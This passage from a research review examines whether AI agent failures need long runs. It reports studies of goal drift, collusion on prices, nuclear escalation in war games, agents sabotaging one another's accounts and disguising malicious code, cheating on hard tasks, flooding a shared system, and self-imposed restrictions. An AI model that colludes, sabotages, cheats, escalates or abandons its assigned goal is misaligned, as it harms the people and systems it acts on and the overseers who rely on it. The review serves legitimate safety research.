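| Belief in a broken computer | AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro | within 2 weeks | calendar time | memory |
| Self-imposed restrictions | AI Village, GPT-5.6 Luna | over one summer | calendar time | memory |
| Gradual goal drift | AI Village, Claude Opus 4.8 | within 4 months | calendar time | duration |

These onset times are upper limits, because researchers recorded when they noticed a behaviour and rarely tested for it earlier. The last column is a judgement, since few of the cases had a control.

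Most of the dramatic failures came early. The failures most likely to need a long run are those in the last three rows, where an agent kept rereading its own notes or repeating its own work. Even these took less running time than the dates suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was active for only about 30 hours over its two weeks, so an agent that never paused could have reached the same point in little more than a day. Neglect of a goal doesn't always build up slowly either, since o3 abandoned one for a spreadsheet within a week.

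Some early failures depended on how hard the agents' tasks were. DeepMind's agents began to cheat once they reached harder conjectures, according to the passage that skybrian quotes. OpenAI's agents opened their message board in July during tasks that many of them could not complete. Fortune (2026) traces the habit back to 7 May, when OpenAI was training a model on tasks that should have been impossible under the rules of the test.

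### Why a fault may appear late

A rare event is more likely to happen in a long run because the agents take more actions. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each action, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event is about 10% after 100 actions, 63% after 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 99% after 4,600. The agent is no more likely to do harm at action 1,000 than at its first action. Ten agents that take 100 actions each also take 1,000 actions in total, so a developer could find this kind of fault in an afternoon by running many copies at once.

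However, copies of one model do not act independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Suppose the 1,000 actions come in 100 groups of ten, and all ten agents in a group always do the same thing. There are then only 100 independent chances of a harmful event. The probability of at least one falls from 63% to about 10%, but each one that happens involves all ten agents in a group.

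A fault can also appear late because something builds up, such as errors in the agent's notes, and makes each action riskier than the last. Or the risk may be close to zero until something triggers the fault, such as a deadline, a harder problem or a neighbour burning down the agent's house.

All three explanations can produce the same record from a long run. In an invented example, each of them leads to an average of one incident per 1,000 actions:

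- With more chances, the risk stays at 0.1% per action.
- With slow accumulation, the risk starts at 0.0002% and rises by that amount at every action, reaching 0.2% by the thousandth.
- With a late trigger, nothing happens until action 900, when a deadline causes one incident.

An experiment could tell them apart by comparing long runs with short ones. Some of the short runs would start with a fresh agent, some with the notes of an agent that had already taken 1,000 actions, and some with the trigger moved to the beginning. The expected numbers of incidents are:

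| Explanation | 10 runs of 1,000 actions | 100 fresh runs of 100 actions | The same, with old notes | The same, with an early trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chances | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow accumulation | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Late trigger | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The third column of numbers applies only if whatever accumulates is in the notes. If it is in the environment, as when a fishery is running out of fish, the researchers would have to copy the environment too. The explanations may also combine in real faults, for example if a deadline does more harm to an agent whose notes are already distorted.

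### Goal drift and errors over many steps

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a stock-trading simulation to test whether an agent would return to its real goal after a long detour. The agent had to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in a fund, but first it had to pursue profit for a set number of steps as a means to that end. All four models drifted more after a longer detour. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with detours of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, and its only lapse was a slight failure to sell stocks left over from the detour.

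Arike and colleagues then tested the length of the detour separately from its content. When they replaced the detour with a single repeated token that filled the same amount of the context window, drift mostly fell well below its earlier level. When they replaced the agent's own replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of those replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour and that the amount of text mattered little. Most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

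Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. They measured drift from how the agent had invested its budget:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

A fund with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Over 30 steps, with news stories and emails urging the agent to change course, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted for 30 steps, several continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

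This is close to the "old notes" test, and it points to accumulated context as the cause, at least for some 2025 models. A fresh agent did well with an empty history and badly with a history of another agent's mistakes. The result is relevant to the AI Village's unanswered question about whether a new Gemini with an empty memory would still blame its computer. It also suggests that replacing a failing agent with a better model may not be enough if the new agent inherits the old one's records.

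Part of the measured drift, though, came from stocks the agents had inherited. In a version where the goal changed partway through, most models recognised the new goal and invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks. This violated the prompt's instruction to use the whole budget, but it is a milder failure than adopting the wrong goal. Each trading experiment had only ten runs per model, and the effect of an inherited history differed when the researchers moved the test to a simulated emergency room.

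Mistakes in simple tasks can accumulate in a similar way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. When the researchers showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. This works only if the task does not depend on older turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappears when models reason before they answer. It also reports that, late in a run, the model more often mistook new codes for ones it had already seen. The growing list of codes may have interfered with its memory of them.

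Even without accumulation, small error rates make long tasks hard. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 14% chance of getting 196 in a row right (0.99¹⁹⁶). *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a run of 196 dependent tool calls as evidence that decline is not inevitable. The model was computing MD5, a formula that turns a file into a short fingerprint, and an uncorrected slip would normally spoil the result. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by having the model repeat each basic operation and taking the most common answer. This kind of checking can keep the error rate per step low enough for a long task, provided each step has a right answer.

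Failure may also come suddenly. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) varied how long a task was, how much the agent had to keep track of and how often that changed. Near a critical boundary, adding one step could turn success into failure. Independent errors would not explain this, because at 99% accuracy per step, one more step only multiplies the chance of success by 0.99. The agents lost track of the situation before they began making invalid moves. Stronger models also had a boundary but reached it later, so success at one length is weak evidence of success in a slightly longer run. Developers may be able to find the boundary quickly by giving an agent more to keep track of instead of a longer run.

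### A fishery that collapses in month four

Accumulation can happen in a shared environment even if every agent behaves the same way each day. GovSim, a game from 2024, has agents share a resource such as a lake full of fish. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes up to 12 months in which agents alternate between fishing and discussion. In the version without discussion that *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses, the lake holds up to 100 fish, whatever remains after the catch doubles, and the population collapses if it falls below five. If *F* is the number of fish and *C* the total catch, next month's number is

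2 × (*F* − *C*), up to 100

Five agents can each take ten fish a month from a lake of 100 fish indefinitely, because the remaining 50 double to 100. If each takes 11, the lake has 90 fish in the second month, 70 in the third and 30 in the fourth, when the agents empty it, although none of them has become greedier. The first month's catch is only a tenth too large, so a short test could easily miss the problem.

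This failure needs a longer run, but only of about four decisions per agent, and an agent that does the arithmetic can predict it fairly easily. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource in the original study, mostly because the rest could not reason about long-term consequences. Larger commercial models survived more often, according to *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026). However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models failed even when they lost nothing by coordinating.

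### Price agreements in the first few rounds

Pricing experiments show that collusion can develop quickly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The agents could not send each other messages, but each saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and could leave itself notes. Over 42 runs, the agents soon reached prices above the competitive level. A version of the paper from August 2026 reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

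Unlike the Arena, the experiment also varied the wording of the instructions. Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit, but one repeated this aim and the other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales volume. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, and considerably higher with the prompt that repeated the aim. A company could therefore push its agents towards higher prices without mentioning competitors or agreements.

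To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset completed runs to an early period, between 2 and 13, and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices, so a single sentence could affect prices without hundreds of periods of history.

Agents that can talk may agree even sooner. Anthropic gave groups of three to eight agents a private channel in a pricing game. One agent proposed coordination in the first round, and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Agents without a channel matched one another's prices to the penny on a public board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. That evidence is weaker, because competing sellers with the same costs would also end up at the same price. Knowing how far the shared price was above cost would help distinguish collusion from competition.

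Collusion also seems common enough that researchers don't need a long run to see it. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues often found collusion-like coordination across repeated trials and many kinds of interaction. Incentives explain these results better than duration does, although a model can still refuse to collude, as GPT-5.5 did in the Arena.

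### Escalation before a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each of 329 turns across 21 games, both players announced an intention and then privately chose an action. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 175 is nuclear posturing, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not their scores.

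The median score of GPT-5.2's highest-scoring action in a game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Games with a deadline averaged 11.1 turns, and games without one averaged 21.6. The model was therefore more dangerous in the shorter games, which is hard to explain by effects that accumulate over a run or by longer runs offering more chances. In one game it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. A random accident built into the simulation, rather than the model's own choice, raised this to full nuclear war.

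The deadline looks like a late trigger for the attack, but deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, which also differed in what was at stake. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines and stakes. A cleaner test would keep the scenario the same and move the deadline from turn 20 to turn 5. If the deadline is the cause, the attack should also come earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 would be a useful comparison because it typically reached about 850 with or without a deadline.

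Incompatible goals can be enough to start a conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran the experiment 120 times for each model, with each run lasting four hours. Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

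A longer run also gave the agents time to make peace. Most conflicts between Opus 4.8 agents and between agents on Anthropic's Mythos models ended within two hours. In some Mythos runs, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. A test that stopped after the first lockout would have recorded only the attack. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Given the same amount of time, most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

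### When the number of agents matters more than time

Adding a third participant is enough to cause some loops. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), three agents tried to arrange a meeting, but each started its reply before seeing the latest message, so the proposals kept changing and the group did not agree. A rule about taking turns might have helped, but longer memories would not have.

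Larger groups can also work less well over the same period. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game together for 12 hours. With more agents, a smaller share of the proposed code changes made it into the shared program, and that share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents on those models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them. Newer models did better, in some cases largely because the agents avoided one another's files.

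In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. A whole group using this tactic can block the system for everyone, while a single agent might only be a nuisance.

Group size affects opinions less predictably. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that groups can develop biases that the individual agents lack, and that these biases do not simply increase with group size. The pattern depends on the model, and above a critical size the outcome becomes predictable. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compares groups of 20 to 500 agents on three models, including GPT-5 mini. In larger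 groups, the majority's influence stayed about the same or became slightly stronger, while the agents' own leanings tended to have less influence. A small test group may therefore understate how readily a large one settles on a bad opinion, however long either runs.

### Cooperative norms that form, last or fail

Agents can establish a shared convention quickly when nobody gains by breaking it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents from groups of 24 and asked each to pick one of ten letters. Agents gained 100 points for matching and lost 50 for failing to match. They remembered their last five interactions and did not know that they belonged to a larger group. With every model except the oldest, the whole group agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agreed about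 as quickly.

In one model's early interactions, agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Once a letter became slightly more common, agents that used it matched more often and so kept it, which made it more common still.

A settled convention usually lasted until the researchers added agents that always used a different letter. Changing the group's choice took only 2% of the agents (one in a group of 48) for one convention on Llama 3, but 67% for another on Llama 2. Groups on Llama 3.1 sometimes dropped a weaker convention without any added agents. A convention can therefore look stable for a long time and still be easy to overturn, which a tester could discover by adding a few of these agents on the first day.

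Generosity is harder to sustain, because each agent can gain by leaving it to others. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents began with ten units each and took turns as donors. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No pair met twice, so an agent could expect a return on its gift only if others rewarded its reputation. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived and passed their strategies on to six new agents. This continued for ten generations.

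A standard result says that helping only those with a good reputation can resist simple free riders if

*qb* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the donor, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *q* is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's reputation. When *b* is 2*c*, *q* has to be more than one half. From the second round on, donors always saw what the recipient had last given, so *q* was probably high enough. All three models tested had much the same opportunity to cooperate under the rules.

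More time made some societies more cooperative and others less so, and the results differed by model. Agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations in three of five runs. GPT-4o's average resources declined in all five runs, and several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved before cooperation collapsed.

The first generation may have decided the outcome. In the three successful Claude runs, agents initially gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared to 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold is bound to fail. Five runs are too few to establish this, because even if the starting level made no difference, the three most generous starts would be the three successes one time in ten by chance.

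Letting agents spend resources to take resources away from a partner also affected societies differently. The Claude societies tended to become richer, although their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% and became poorer. These are 2024 models, so the results are not a basis for ranking current ones. Newer agents still have trouble with this kind of norm. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which poses the same temptation as the two water sellers' price agreement, Anthropic's agents could communicate, and they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

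A norm can also fail when the rewards change, as the ban on cheating did for some of DeepMind's agents. The self-governing agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* instead kept to a norm that no longer suited their situation. When their fishery could no longer feed all five, they readily drafted laws to remove a member but almost never passed them, although their institutions could act and the sacrifice might have saved the group.

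Longer observations have not settled how much agents learn from one another. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed a year of Chirper.ai, a social network with 32,000 agents and seven million posts and interactions. It found that agents connected with others like themselves and influenced one another, whereas the Maryland study of Moltbook found no such influence over a much shorter period. A year may have given the influence time to build up, but the platforms, agents and methods also differed. Researchers could check whether time explains the difference by applying the Maryland tests to Chirper.ai's first weeks and then to the whole year.
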